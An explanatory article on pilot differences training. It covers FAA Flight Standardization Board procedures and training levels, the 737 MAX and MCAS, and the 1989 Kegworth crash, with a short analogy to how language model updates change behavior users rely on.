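# Aircraft differences training and the Boeing 737 MAX as a precedent for changed automation behavior

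## What differences training is and why changed automation is hard to relearn

Differences training is the instruction pilots receive when they already fly one version of an aircraft and are about to fly another. It is usually short. When a pilot with years in one model of the Boeing 737 moves to a newer one, the airline teaches only what has changed and relies on the pilot's experience for the rest. This works if the list of changes is correct and pilots can drop the habits that the changes have made wrong. Both conditions have failed at times, most notoriously with the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

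### Type ratings and the kinds of training

In the United States, a pilot needs a type rating to command a jet or any large airplane. *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), a guidance document from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines the rating as a one-time, permanent endorsement on the pilot's certificate. The endorsement names the make and type of aircraft, and it stays the same when the manufacturer introduces a new version within that type.

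Boeing delivered the first 737 in the 1960s and has since redesigned the airplane three times. A 2026 draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the 737 puts all four generations under a single rating, B-737.

| Generation | Main models |
|---|---|
| Original | 737-100, -200 |
| Classic | 737-300, -400, -500 |
| Next Generation (NG) | 737-600, -700, -800, -900 |
| MAX | 737-7, -8, -8200, -9, -10 |

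A captain who earned the rating on a 737-200, with its round dials, therefore needs no new rating for a 737-10 and its large screens. An airline captain does need training, though. The federal rules for airlines, in the eCFR's *Subpart N—Training Program* (the eCFR is the government's online text of its regulations), sort training mainly by what the pilot has done before:

- *Initial training* is for pilots who have never served in the same job on an airplane of the same group, propeller or jet. A turboprop captain who joins a jet fleet as captain starts here.
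- *Transition training* is for pilots who have done the same job on another airplane of that group, such as an Airbus captain who becomes a 737 captain.
- *Differences training* is for pilots who have served on a type and will now do the same job on a variation of it, if the FAA finds that they need it. A 737 NG captain moving to the MAX is the case that matters most here.
- *Recurrent training* keeps pilots proficient on what they already fly. For jet pilots it includes 24 hours of ground instruction unless the FAA allows fewer.

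Under the rules, differences training starts as the whole initial course for the airplane, and the FAA then removes the subjects and maneuvers it finds unnecessary. The FAA also decides the number of hours, for which the rules give no default. The content of the course therefore depends on a judgment about what is different, and a change that nobody noticed or reported is left out, just like a change that needs no teaching.

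The Flight Standardization Board (FSB), a panel of FAA staff, makes this judgment. It compares a base aircraft, normally the version pilots already know, with a candidate aircraft, the new or changed one. The results go into differences tables. These list each change in design or procedure and the minimum level of training and checking it requires, from A (reading a bulletin can be enough) to E (a full flight simulator or the airplane itself).

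Under the eCFR text, an airline's program must also qualify crews in new equipment and procedures, "including modifications to airplanes". A pilot can therefore need some training on the same airplane after engineers modify it, even if its model name hasn't changed.

FLYING's *Paper Training* shows how little differences training can involve. In it, an airline pilot whose dual type rating covered the Boeing 757 recalls that the only real training on that airplane was a differences bulletin, which crews received just before it entered service. The pilot came to think this was a bad idea, and saw it repeated when American Airlines changed its standard operating procedures through a 36-page bulletin with no simulator session. This is one person's view, but it illustrates the temptation to give little training to pilots who already hold the rating, because on paper they look nearly trained.

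### Cockpit automation and its modes

Many of the changes between versions of a modern airliner are in its automation. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, the autothrottle sets engine power, and the flight management computer steers the aircraft along the route the crew entered before departure. Pilots spend much of a flight giving these systems instructions and watching the results.

The systems can respond differently to the same instruction depending on their mode. In one climb mode, the autopilot holds the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. In another, it holds the rate of climb, and the airspeed can fall if the engines do not produce enough thrust. On some airliners, a single knob sets either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode, so the same two digits can mean a gentle 3.3-degree descent or a much faster one at 3,300 feet per minute. Small text labels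 on the main display show which mode is active.

Typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on is a mode error, an action that would be right if the device were in a different setting. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA on how pilots work with automation, point out that such an error requires both a user who has lost track of the setting and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on the setting. Modes can also change without a new command. An autopilot that reaches its target altitude switches from climbing to holding level. Everyone wants that switch, but other automatic switches are less obvious and pilots miss them.

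### Mental models and automation surprises

To manage all this, pilots rely on a mental model, a working idea of what the system will do, when it fails and how to correct it. A driver has the same kind of model of her satellite navigation unit. She knows that it picks sensible routes but loses its position in one tunnel, and that she should ignore it there until the signal returns. She can do this without understanding the electronics.

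Pilots' mental models of the automation have gaps, partly because courses are short. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the others in service. Airlines also felt pressure to match competitors' shorter courses, and when teaching improved, they tended to cut class time instead of building more skill. Woods and Sarter thought this was a mistake because, in their reading of the evidence, new automation adds to what a pilot must know, as the job becomes supervising machines and handling unusual cases.

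An automation surprise occurs when automation does something that its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Woods and Sarter collected the questions that pilots ask at such moments, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" In the sequence they describe, the problem begins well before the surprise, when something such as a mistaken entry or an automatic mode change leaves the automation set to do something the crew does not expect. The displays usually show the relevant information, but the crew does not notice the mismatch until the airplane does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend. By then, the crew has less time to correct the problem.

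They found the risk greatest when automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model has a gap, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Their evidence came from conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, all on the airliners of the 1980s and 1990s. Most of the breakdowns they saw did no harm because experienced crews caught them. This is reassuring about pilots, but it also means that a poor design or an inadequate course can stay in use for years without anyone being harmed.

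### Negative transfer

People moving to a changed system may have wrong habits as well as gaps in their knowledge. Negative transfer is the harm done when they apply a habit that was right on the old system to the new one. Besnard, in *Interface changes causing accidents. An empirical study of negative transfer*, attributes it to experts saving effort. They reuse actions that worked on the old device because working everything out afresh takes too much attention. Most people have experienced a mild form with software. *The cognitive costs of upgrades*, a review of why users dislike new versions, uses the same concept to explain the burden of relearning a program they had mastered.

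Drawing on earlier research, Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025) report in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* that negative transfer mostly arises between tasks that look very similar but differ in some essential respect. A familiar cockpit with one thing changed does not put a pilot on guard the way a wholly unfamiliar one does.

Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two Aircraft* describes a group of business-jet pilots who regularly flew six aircraft. In five of them, the glideslope indicator, a pointer that shows whether an airplane is above or below the correct path to the runway, was on the left of the attitude display instead of in its usual place on the right. Four of those five had a different pointer on the right, which showed whether the airplane was flying too fast or too slow. A pilot who glanced to the right by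 habit would see a moving needle there and mistake speed for height.

It is hard to say how often negative transfer causes real trouble. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies specifically on the subject, most of them in laboratory settings far from professional flying, and they quote older reviewers who found anecdotes common and convincing experiments rare. They also interviewed ten training experts, most of them from commercial aviation, which adds informed experience but no measurement. They accept that transfer between similar tasks is mostly positive. The case for short courses is that a pilot who has flown an NG for ten years will fly a MAX far better than a newcomer would.

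Emergencies are still worth worrying about. In everyday work, people unlearn old habits through practice. A clerk with a new text editor, for example, makes the same slip a few dozen times and then stops. A pilot may meet a given emergency once in a career, and simulator time is expensive, so a habit that has become wrong can go uncorrected until that emergency happens.

### Three kinds of change

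Changes to automation differ in how much warning they give the person who has to use them.

A visible new control is the easiest kind of change to deal with. In February 2025 the FSB analyzed a touchscreen version of the unit through which 737 pilots enter routes and other data, and judged it functionally equivalent to the older unit. Pilots may fumble with the touchscreen at first, but they can see that it is new, which prompts them to ask what has changed.

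A known function that behaves differently gives no such prompt. Drivers discover this in an electric car when they lift their foot off the accelerator and the car brakes instead of coasting. Automatic landing on the 737 is a more serious example. After a fault, the autopilot in a "fail passive" system disconnects and the pilot has to take over, while a "fail operational" system can continue the landing. The FAA draft treats the NG and MAX landing systems as identical and requires no differences training between them, except for pilots who switch between the fail passive and fail operational versions. The exception is sensible because the difference appears only after a fault close to the ground.

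The hardest case is a function that the user does not know exists. A driver who has never heard of lane-keeping assistance and feels the steering wheel tug in a rented car will suspect the wind or a flat tire, and will not think to look for an off switch. The aviation example is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on the 737 MAX that pushes the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. It responds to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which a vane on each side of the nose measures. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first MAX crash, so they could not look up a checklist for it by name. An unknown function meets two of Woods and Sarter's three conditions, because it acts without a command and the user's mental model does not include it.

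### Two errors of stale experience

When a system changes and its user's mental model does not, the user may trust functions that have become worse or distrust functions that have become better. Suppose the manufacturer updates the driver's navigation unit. If the unit now works perfectly in the tunnel, she will still ignore its directions there. If it has also begun to send cars down a closed road, she will follow it, because it has always been reliable outside the tunnel.

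The first error resembles automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the system without consulting readily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. Stale trust looks more like the weak form. The driver has stopped checking the route because years of checking turned up no problems, which was reasonable until the update. Telling her to be less trusting in general would not address the problem, which is that she doesn't know the system has changed.

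Misplaced distrust gets less attention than misplaced trust, and it may last longer. People who ignore a system that has improved never see the evidence that would change their minds, whereas people who trust a system that has got worse will eventually see it fail.

### Language models

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It uses those predictions to answer questions, summarize documents or write code. People usually reach it through a product that adds other software, such as standing instructions, safety filters and a search tool. Here, a model update means any change to the model or to that surrounding software that can alter the model's behavior, whether or not the change is announced. An update can change what the model gets right, which requests it refuses, how confident its answers sound and which actions it takes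 without the user's approval, while the text box may look the same as before. Many updates are therefore cases of a known function behaving differently, and some add a function that users have not heard of.

An update can also improve a model overall and still break things that used to work. A case that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong is called a negative flip. If the old model misses ten of 100 questions and the new one misses six, the score rises from 90 to 94. But if only one of those six was among the original ten, the update has fixed nine answers and broken five. An analyst who had learned to double-check exactly those ten would now make nine unnecessary checks and miss the five new errors.

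People look to aviation for guidance because it has decades of experience with automation that behaves strangely and with the people who supervise it. Woods (2025), one of the two researchers who wrote about automation surprises in 1998, extends the warning to AI agents, arguing that software will misbehave as people delegate more authority to it and that greater capability makes the consequences larger. This is a broad argument from analogy. Aviation offers a more practical example for updates, because a regulator's staff compare the old version of an aircraft with the new one and set the minimum training airline crews need before they carry passengers in it.

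## How regulators decide how much retraining a changed aircraft needs

The FAA's procedure for comparing two versions of an aircraft is in Advisory Circular 120-53C, which replaced 120-53B in September 2025. The circular is guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another method, but it describes how the FAA's evaluation panel, the Flight Standardization Board (FSB), normally works. Airlines base their differences courses on the board's reports.

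The procedure exists partly to save money. The FAA issued the first version in 1991. *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-53A, Crew Qualification and Pilot Type Rating Requirements* (2007), the FAA's draft of the next version, lists lower training costs as a benefit of crediting pilots for what two aircraft have in common. The draft also shifted the paperwork's emphasis from what two aircraft share to how they differ. A manufacturer would show that two aircraft are alike by demonstrating an absence of differences, so the result would depend heavily on whether its list of differences is complete.

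### The manufacturer's list

The current procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, names a base aircraft and a candidate aircraft.
2. It lists the differences that matter for training in a preliminary differences table and proposes a level for each.
3. It proposes tests, the aircraft or simulators to use, and what each possible result would mean. The FSB's chair must accept this plan before anyone flies.
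4. Pilots take the tests, and the FSB judges the results.
5. The FSB sends its draft to the manufacturer, airlines, pilots' associations and others for comment, then publishes the final minimums.
6. Each airline writes a course that meets or exceeds those minimums, and the FAA inspector assigned to the airline approves it.

One table covers differences in design and another covers differences in maneuvers. Each row describes a difference, records whether it changes the aircraft's flight characteristics or the crew's procedures, and gives a level for training and a level for checking. In the FAA's sample tables, a new tailskid adds an item to the walk-around inspection and gets the lowest level for training and checking. A speedbrake that pilots can now set to different positions changes both flight characteristics and procedures, and gets the second-highest level for training and checking.

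A difference gets no level if it has no effect on flight safety or on the knowledge, skills and abilities a pilot needs. An item can therefore be missing from the table because someone judged it harmless, and the manufacturer makes that judgment first. The circular recommends that manufacturers hand over the data, "if any", behind their findings of "no impact".

The choice of base aircraft also matters, because each generation of the 737 can look like a modest step from the one before even if the first and last have little in common. The 2025 circular therefore calls for a base aircraft that lets the FSB consider both the changes accumulated over the design's whole life and the largest individual differences. The FAA's draft report on the 737 marks a direct move from the original 737 or the Classic to the MAX as "not evaluated", so airlines have no FAA minimum for a short course covering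 that move.

### Training and checking levels

The FSB sets separate levels for training and checking and writes them as a pair. C/B means Level C training followed by a Level B check.

| Level | Minimum training | Suited to | Check after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin, handout or manual page | A new version of something the pilot already understands | None at the time |
| B | A lecture, video or computer tutorial | Systems that work in similar ways but need explaining | Oral or written exam, or a computer self-test |
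| C | Practice on a device that reproduces a system | A task that takes skill as well as knowledge | A demonstration on a device of that kind |
| D | Practice on a device that can fly maneuvers in real time | Skills that pilots must combine in flight | Usually a partial proficiency check |
| E | A high-grade full flight simulator or the aircraft | Large differences, usually in handling | Usually a full proficiency check |

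In its 2007 draft, the FAA gave two examples from Boeing aircraft. It classed the difference between the hydraulic systems of the 757-200 and the 767-200 as Level B because pilots needed only knowledge that a computer course could cover. It classed the differences in displays and switch positions between the 767-200 and the 767-400 as Level D because pilots had to practice whole tasks.

The boundary between levels D and E has the largest commercial consequences. Two versions of an aircraft under the same type certificate (the FAA's approval of the design) share a type rating if their differences require no more than level D training. Differences that require level E training normally lead to a separate rating, although the FAA makes an exception for equipment such as head-up displays, which project flight information in front of the pilot's eyes.

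The lower boundaries are less clear. The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), which advises the FAA, complained about this in its recommendation *Flight Standardization Board Training Differences & Device Levels Requirements* (2021), four years before the new circular. It pointed out that the FAA defined Levels A and B by the method of instruction but C and D by the training device. The committee wanted every level to start from what the pilot must be able to do.

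Level A training depends most on the individual pilot. The FAA assumes that pilots who receive the information will understand it and comply. Nobody tests them on it at the time, though later recurrent checks should include it. The FAA therefore limits Level A to changes that meet certain conditions, including "No safety impact if information is not reviewed or is forgotten." One of its examples is a new engine mount that causes more vibration in descent. A pilot who never read the bulletin might be puzzled by the vibration but would not be in danger.

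The condition is less strict than it looks, because it is only one of several situations that can justify Level A. The FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2016), the last revision of 120-53B, already included it, along with a new version of a familiar component and a difference that is obvious in the cockpit. The 2025 text keeps this arrangement, but its summary table lists the situations together without making clear whether all of them must hold.

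In an appendix, ACT ARC proposed removing the condition, arguing that the choice between A and B should depend only on how complex the information is. A changed limit in the flight manual may be important for safety and still be easy to learn by reading. The FAA kept the condition.

The committee was right about how the FAA uses Level A. When a pilot goes from a 737-8 back to the older 737-800, the maximum takeoff weight in the FAA's tables falls from 181,200 to 174,200 pounds, and the FAA assigns this change to Level A. A pilot who forgot it would assume too high a limit, though dispatchers and takeoff calculations should catch the mistake. But the committee's argument is about how easily a pilot can learn a difference, while the condition is about what happens if the pilot never learns it. Some pilots will not read even a one-line bulletin, and at Level A the airline may not find out until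 much later.

### Tests with pilots

The FSB can decide by analysis, without test flights, if a change does not affect handling, makes no significant difference to systems or procedures, and needs no more than Level B training. It did so in February 2018 for a version of the 737-800 converted to carry freight. The 2016 list of changes that typically qualify included "avionics upgrades" (avionics are the aircraft's electronics). In 2025 the FAA narrowed this to minor avionics upgrades.

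For other changes, the FSB chooses from a set of standard tests.

| Test | What it compares | Who takes it | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Whether the two aircraft are functionally equivalent | Pilots current on the base aircraft, with no training on the candidate | Usually T2 and T3. The FSB cannot assign Level A or B unless it allows a retest. |
| T2 | Handling of the two aircraft | Pilots current on the base aircraft, with no training on the candidate | Level E, a separate type rating and T5 |
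| T3 | Pilots' performance after the proposed differences course, against the required standard | Pilots current on the base aircraft who have just taken the course | A better course and a retest with different pilots, or Level E and T5 |
| T4 | A proposed looser schedule for keeping skills current, against the existing one | Pilots the FSB selects for the request | The existing schedule stays, unless a retest succeeds |
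| T5 | Pilots' performance after a full course on a new type, against the required standard | Pilots who have just taken the course | A revised course and normally a retest |

(A sixth test, T6, decides whether takeoffs and landings in one type can count toward a pilot's recent experience in another.)

A manufacturer that expects to need more than Level B can skip T1 and go directly to T2. In September 2017 the FSB used T1 to compare the 737-9 with the slightly smaller 737-8. In May and June 2026 it used T2 and T3 for the 737-10.

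In T1 and T2, each pilot flies a baseline check in the base aircraft, then flies the candidate without preparation. A safety pilot from the manufacturer handles routine duties but may not help with anything that affects the handling comparison. The FSB assesses whether the pilots meet the standard and, in T2, how much harder they find the maneuvers in the candidate.

This is a sensible way to look for negative transfer. If pilots trained only on the old aircraft fly the new one well, their old habits probably still work. However, the FSB tests only the maneuvers it selects. A function that operates only after a sensor fails will not affect the result unless the test includes that failure.

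In T3, pilots take the manufacturer's proposed course and then a flight check. They then fly as they would in airline service, with realistic weather, routes and air traffic control. The FAA adds this phase because a check samples a pilot's skills in a narrow and highly structured setting. The FSB can use it to see what happens when some equipment is out of service, or to explore mistakes that the differences might cause. In choosing scenarios, it should consider how likely a failure is, how serious it would be, and how soon a pilot would notice and correct it.

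The manufacturer's list still influences what the FSB tests. If T3 uses only a partial check, the FSB bases the items it tests on the manufacturer's proposals. The FAA prefers to finish the flights that test the reliability of the aircraft's systems before the FSB does its work, but it allows both at once. According to the circular, if they overlap, the FSB may be unable to evaluate the final flight manual, and may have to repeat tasks if the reliability flights reveal a failure.

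A failed test generally cannot lead to a lower training level. After a failure at Level C, the manufacturer can improve the system, the procedures or the course and try again at C or D. After a failure at D, it can try again at D or accept E. It may propose a lower level later if it redesigns the aircraft or if training methods change significantly.

### The highest level governs, and the full course is the default

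The FSB puts its results in a master table, which has one entry for each pair of aircraft. The entry is the highest level in the corresponding differences tables. If 40 differences need Level A training and 20 need Level B, the entry for training is B. If one more difference needs Level D, the entry becomes D.

The entry is therefore the highest level that any single listed difference requires, no matter how many differences are listed. An item missing from the differences tables cannot raise it, however dangerous the item may be. If the 61st difference, which needs Level D, is left out, the entry stays at B, and an airline cannot tell from the master table that anything is wrong.

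Taking the maximum also ignores the combined effect of many changes, because 20 changes at Level B produce the same entry as one. The FAA has tried to compensate. Under its 2016 edition, inspectors had to make sure that pilots who flew more than two related aircraft did not confuse subtle differences or forget them because there were too many. Under the 2025 edition, the FSB should consider whether the changes together call for more training than any one of them would. These safeguards are useful when there are many changes, but they don't address changes missing from the list.

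By contrast, the federal rule on differences training, the eCFR's *Differences training and related aircraft differences training*, requires the full initial course by default, minus whatever the FAA finds unnecessary. If the FAA has made no finding about a new function, the training must cover it. The rule applies to dispatchers, who help plan and monitor airline flights, as well as crew members.

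The two rules conflict when the table of differences is incomplete. Legally, a subject that no one has examined stays in the course, but the Flight Standardization Board works from a list of differences, and the airline builds a short course from the result. When the FAA approves that course, it in effect treats everything left out as unnecessary, including subjects its staff never considered. The legal default protects pilots only if someone at the FAA knows that a subject needs a decision.

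### A new display and a new software version

The 737 has good examples from near the top and the bottom of the scale. Many NG airplanes have a primary flight display, a screen that puts speed, altitude, attitude and autopilot modes in one place, with a separate navigation display beside it. Classic pilots are used to a different layout. For their move to an NG with these screens, the FAA requires at least:

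- 12 hours of interactive computer-based training,
- 6 hours in a flight training device that can reproduce maneuvers, and
- supervised line flying, in which the pilot works on actual flights under the eye of a company check pilot.

The recommended syllabus has 20 topics, including the airspeed trend vector (an arrow showing the airplane's predicted speed a few seconds ahead) and the warnings that appear when a display loses its data. The master table entry is D/C. For an NG without this display layout, it is only C/B, and an interactive computer course can satisfy the training part.

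The requirement also depends on the direction of the move. Within the NG fleet, a pilot who moves from the older style of display to the newer one needs C/B, but the reverse move requires D/C. This is probably because the pilot loses aids that the newer display provided and has to rebuild the habit of collecting the same information from several places.

A software update to the flight management computer falls at the other end of the scale. Pilots qualified on version U13 may qualify on U14 with Level A training, so they can read about the changes and then fly without a check at the time. The FSB reached the same conclusion for two head-up display models from the same manufacturer.

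Both decisions make sense. Pilots use the flight displays constantly, often under pressure, and cannot learn a new way of reading them from a bulletin. But the scale is limited because it measures how much practice a known difference requires and gives little weight to how easily a pilot could overlook it. A pilot cannot overlook new screens, but one who misses the bulletin on U14 may notice nothing unusual until the computer does something that U13 would not have done. Level A is safe for an update like this if the FSB is right that such a surprise would be harmless.

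### What the 2025 edition added

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after the MAX crashes. The 2025 circular implements several of the act's sections.

Some of the new material concerns human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their use of equipment. Manufacturers proposing a type rating should now consider the number, size and kind of changes to systems, procedures and the pilot's interaction with the flight controls. The FAA can ask for a human-factors analysis of the changes, individually and in combination, and human-factors specialists can advise the FSB.

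The FAA also recommends that manufacturers of large airplanes disclose much more about automation. They should provide safety-critical information about systems whose failure or erroneous operation could be hazardous or catastrophic, including any system that operates a safety-critical control or changes the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. The information should cover each system's purpose, how it can fail and how the crew can tell what mode it is in. The recommendation specifically covers software that an airplane needs because its handling would otherwise break the rules, a description that fits MCAS.

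For airliners with 30 or more seats, and their cargo versions, manufacturers should also justify their assumptions about pilots. If a safety assessment relies on the crew to respond to a failure, the manufacturer should show the FSB why it expects the crew to respond correctly and how long they have before the situation worsens.

This addresses the cause of the missing-item problem, but it has limits. In the circular, "should" marks a recommendation, although a separate federal statute governs the disclosure of safety-critical information. The request for justification also covers only failures that the safety assessment rates "Major" or worse and that operational history has not already settled, so a manufacturer that underrates a failure can leave it out in good faith.

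The other large change is who flies the tests. Under the FAA's 2016 edition, the FAA supplied the pilots for every test except T6. That provision dates from the original 120-53B of November 2013, so it already applied to the July and August 2016 evaluation that led to Level B training for the MAX. For airliners with 30 or more seats, the FSB must now include pilots of varying experience from US and foreign airlines that expect to operate the aircraft. In *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, Godlewski traces this practice to the effort to reapprove the MAX.

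The FAA lists eight pilots for the 737-10 evaluation. Two worked for the FAA and had 15,500 and 35,000 hours of experience. The others were one captain and one first officer from each of the United States, Canada and Ireland, and the least experienced had 2,600 hours. The FSB has no records of the flying experience of pilots who evaluated earlier 737s, so nobody can use its records to check how typical those pilots were of airline crews.

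The wider range of experience is an improvement, because a design that suits a 35,000-hour inspector may confuse a new first officer. But with only eight pilots, the tests are much less likely to catch a difference that troubles few pilots than one that troubles many. If a difference would cause trouble for one pilot in 20, and the pilots' results are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance (0.95 to the eighth power, or 0.66) that all eight will complete the tests without trouble.

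### Europe and the US military

ACT ARC's *Revisions to the Flight Standardization Board Report Template* (2019) explains that national authorities outside the United States without a process of their own relied on FSB reports to justify their airlines' training. A difference missing from an FAA table could therefore also be missing from courses in other countries. ACT ARC also observed that manufacturers' difference tables contain far more data than the FAA's. Airlines can get more detail from those tables, but they still rely on the manufacturer to have listed the change.

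The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) runs a similar process. Its training minimums form part of an aircraft's operational suitability data, a package of information that the manufacturer prepares and EASA approves. EASA first published its specifications for the pilot-training part in January 2014. The second edition is *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Operational Suitability Data (OSD)* (2021).

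The European master table follows the same logic as the American one. In the proposal for the second edition, EASA described its entries as the highest levels in the underlying difference tables, so an item missing from those tables has no effect on the master table either. EASA uses the levels for training, checking and currency (the practice a pilot needs to stay qualified), whereas the FAA removed its currency levels in 2016. When commenters brought up the minimum number of supervised flights after a course, EASA left the number to the airline and its national authority.

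The FAA's minimums for differences training apply to airlines and some other civil operators. The US armed services decide how to train their own crews, even on aircraft that are nearly identical to airliners. In its 737 report, the FAA groups the Navy's C-40A transport with the civil 737-700C, and it keeps a public list of military aircraft that qualify for the B-737 rating. A Navy pilot's experience can therefore count toward a civil certificate, but the Navy does not have to follow the FAA's table when it trains that pilot on a changed aircraft.

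## Kegworth, 1989: pilots who distrusted a gauge that had been improved

On 8 January 1989, two years before the FAA first issued its procedure for comparing aircraft, a nearly new Boeing 737-400 crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth, in central England. Its left engine had failed, and the pilots had shut down the right one. Forty-seven of the 118 passengers died. Trimble, who led the investigation for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), examined, among other things, two beliefs the captain had brought from older aircraft (*Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, 1990).

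### The flight

The British Midland flight left London Heathrow for Belfast at 7:52 p.m. About 13 minutes later, as it climbed through 28,300 feet, the outer part of a fan blade in the left engine broke off. The airflow through the engine broke down several times in 20 seconds. The pilots felt heavy shuddering and smelled burning, and the captain also saw smoke, but no fire warning sounded.

The captain took control from the first officer, disconnected the autopilot and asked which engine was causing the trouble. "It's the le... it's the right one," the first officer replied. The captain told him to throttle it back, 19 seconds after the vibration began.

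The shuddering stopped almost as soon as the pilots throttled back the right engine, but this was a coincidence. They had first disconnected the autothrottle, which at that moment had set the damaged left engine to slightly less power than before, and the lower setting allowed that engine to recover. Trimble thought that only an exceptional crew would have questioned whether throttling back the right engine had stopped the shuddering.

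They cut off the right engine's fuel about two minutes after the vibration began, and the smell cleared. They headed for nearby East Midlands Airport. The left engine ran well enough at the low power of the descent, but it vibrated violently again when the captain added power for the approach. Four minutes later, at 900 feet and 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, the engine lost most of its thrust. The first officer could not restart the right engine. The aircraft hit a field, crossed the motorway and broke up on the far embankment, about 900 meters short of the runway. Of the 79 survivors, 74 had serious injuries.

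### One day of training on the new version

Both pilots had qualified on the 737-300 before they moved to the -400.

| | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Total flying hours | 13,176 | 3,290 |
| Hours on all 737s | 763 | 192 |
| Hours on the 737-400 | 23 | 53 |
| Jets flown before the 737 | Several years on types including the DC-9 | None |
| Completed 737-300 training | December 1987 | July 1988 |
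| Qualified on the 737-400 | October 1988 | October 1988 |

The -300 course consisted of 12 days of instruction on the aircraft's systems, followed by sessions in a full flight simulator. The -400 course took one day and was roughly equivalent to Level B on the FAA's later scale. It covered the differences between the two versions, including changes to the air conditioning, and introduced the new electronic display for the engine instruments.

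British Midland had no access to a simulator with that display. Pilots new to it made their first few flights under supervision, but the readings on an ordinary flight are normal. As Trimble pointed out, a pilot was therefore likely to first see abnormal readings on the display in a real aircraft with a failing engine. The training met the requirements of the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which did not include simulator practice.

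### The vibration gauge

Each engine had a vibration gauge with a scale that ended at 5. Investigators tested the equipment and found that the left gauge would have reached 5 within about two seconds of the blade failure. It stayed there for about three minutes, until roughly a minute after the pilots had shut down the other engine. Neither pilot remembered seeing a high reading. The captain said he rarely looked at these gauges because he believed they were prone to false readings.

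On older jets, the captain would have been right to distrust the vibration gauge. The early gauges responded to vibration from almost any source, including a rough runway during takeoff. When the FAA began to require them in 1974, it admitted that the detectors were less reliable than the engines they monitored. Airlines later removed them from several types, including the DC-9, which the captain had flown. Some British companies had permission to fly other jets with the gauges disconnected.

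The system on the 737-300 and -400 was much better. It tracked the speeds of the engine's rotating parts and filtered out vibration at other frequencies. But the captain's 737 training did not draw his attention to the improvement, and none of his simulator exercises involved high engine vibration. He had flown hundreds of hours with the better gauge but seldom looked at it, so he had little chance to notice that the false readings had gone.

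The one written prompt he had was a bulletin Boeing issued in March 1988, three months after he finished the -300 course. Its procedure for high engine vibration told pilots to reduce thrust on the affected engine if the gauge read above 4 and the crew could feel the airframe shake. British Midland sent a copy to all its 737 pilots. Trimble thought both men should have known about it, but he noted that it drew attention to the gauges only implicitly. A pilot could have read it and still thought the gauge was useless.

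The same kind of blade failed on two more British 737-400s in June 1989, and both crews correctly identified which engine to throttle back. On the first flight, operated by Dan Air, the captain relied entirely on the vibration gauge because he saw no difference between the engines on the other instruments. The British Midland crew on the second flight saw high vibration and a low, fluctuating fan speed. These incidents are good evidence that the gauge could have prevented the Kegworth accident, but weaker evidence of what an unprepared crew would have done, because the AAIB had published a bulletin on Kegworth in March and the pilots had probably heard about the mistake.

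In two bird strikes, crews felt vibration well before the new gauge showed much, because this engine responded weakly to small imbalances at takeoff speeds. So pilots needed to know that a very high reading was strong evidence of damage, but that a low one did not rule it out.

Outdated distrust of the gauge helps explain why the captain did not check it, but it cannot explain why the first officer also missed the reading. The first officer had never flown a jet before the 737, so he probably had no old distrust to unlearn.

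### Smoke in the cockpit

The captain also believed that the air conditioning drew most of the passenger cabin's air from the right engine. He later said he had thought the smoke was coming forward from the cabin, so he suspected that engine.

Trimble accepted that this reasoning might have worked fairly well on other aircraft the captain had flown. But on the 737-400, the cockpit got its air from the left engine and the passenger cabin got its air from both. Smoke in the cockpit therefore suggested, if anything, a problem with the left engine.

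The captain's belief about the air conditioning may have had little effect on his decision, although this looks like a clear case of negative transfer. He had only seconds to think before giving the order, and he did not confirm there was smoke in the cabin until after the shutdown. Trimble considered it more likely that he accepted the first officer's answer. The belief may have done more to reassure him afterward, when the smoke cleared and the flight service manager told him there had been smoke in the cabin.

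Neither pilot had learned that a damaged fan could fill the cockpit with fumes without an engine fire. The imbalance made the blade tips rub against the soft seals around them, and the resulting fumes entered the air conditioning. Boeing's course did not mention this. The aircraft's checklist had separate procedures for smoke and for vibration, but none for the two together.

### A display that was harder to read at a glance

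The new display replaced full-length mechanical pointers with short rows of lights around the edge of each dial. The vibration gauges were on the smaller, secondary part of the display. When the left vibration pointer reached the top of its scale, it was close to a larger oil-quantity reading in the same color. Nothing flashed or changed color to draw attention to the gauge.

A few months after the accident, investigators surveyed 120 pilots, more than 90 percent of those in the UK who had used the display. Fewer than 10 percent reported difficulty converting to it, and most thought it showed engine readings clearly. But 64 percent of British Midland's pilots, and 39 percent of those at other airlines, thought it did not draw attention effectively to rapid changes. The recent accident may have made British Midland's pilots more critical. Trimble also warned that people tend to prefer the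 instruments they are used to.

The display was working correctly, and he attributed the wrong diagnosis to how quickly the pilots reacted. He still thought the display's design might have contributed, and that a visual warning beside the vibration gauge would probably have prevented the mistake. Some other aircraft, including the Boeing 757, already alerted their crews to high vibration.

Regulators had approved the display in October 1988, apparently without thoroughly evaluating how well ordinary airline pilots could read it. In an appendix on human factors, the investigators argued that approval by company pilots was not enough. They wanted average airline pilots to take part in a structured assessment before any new display entered service.

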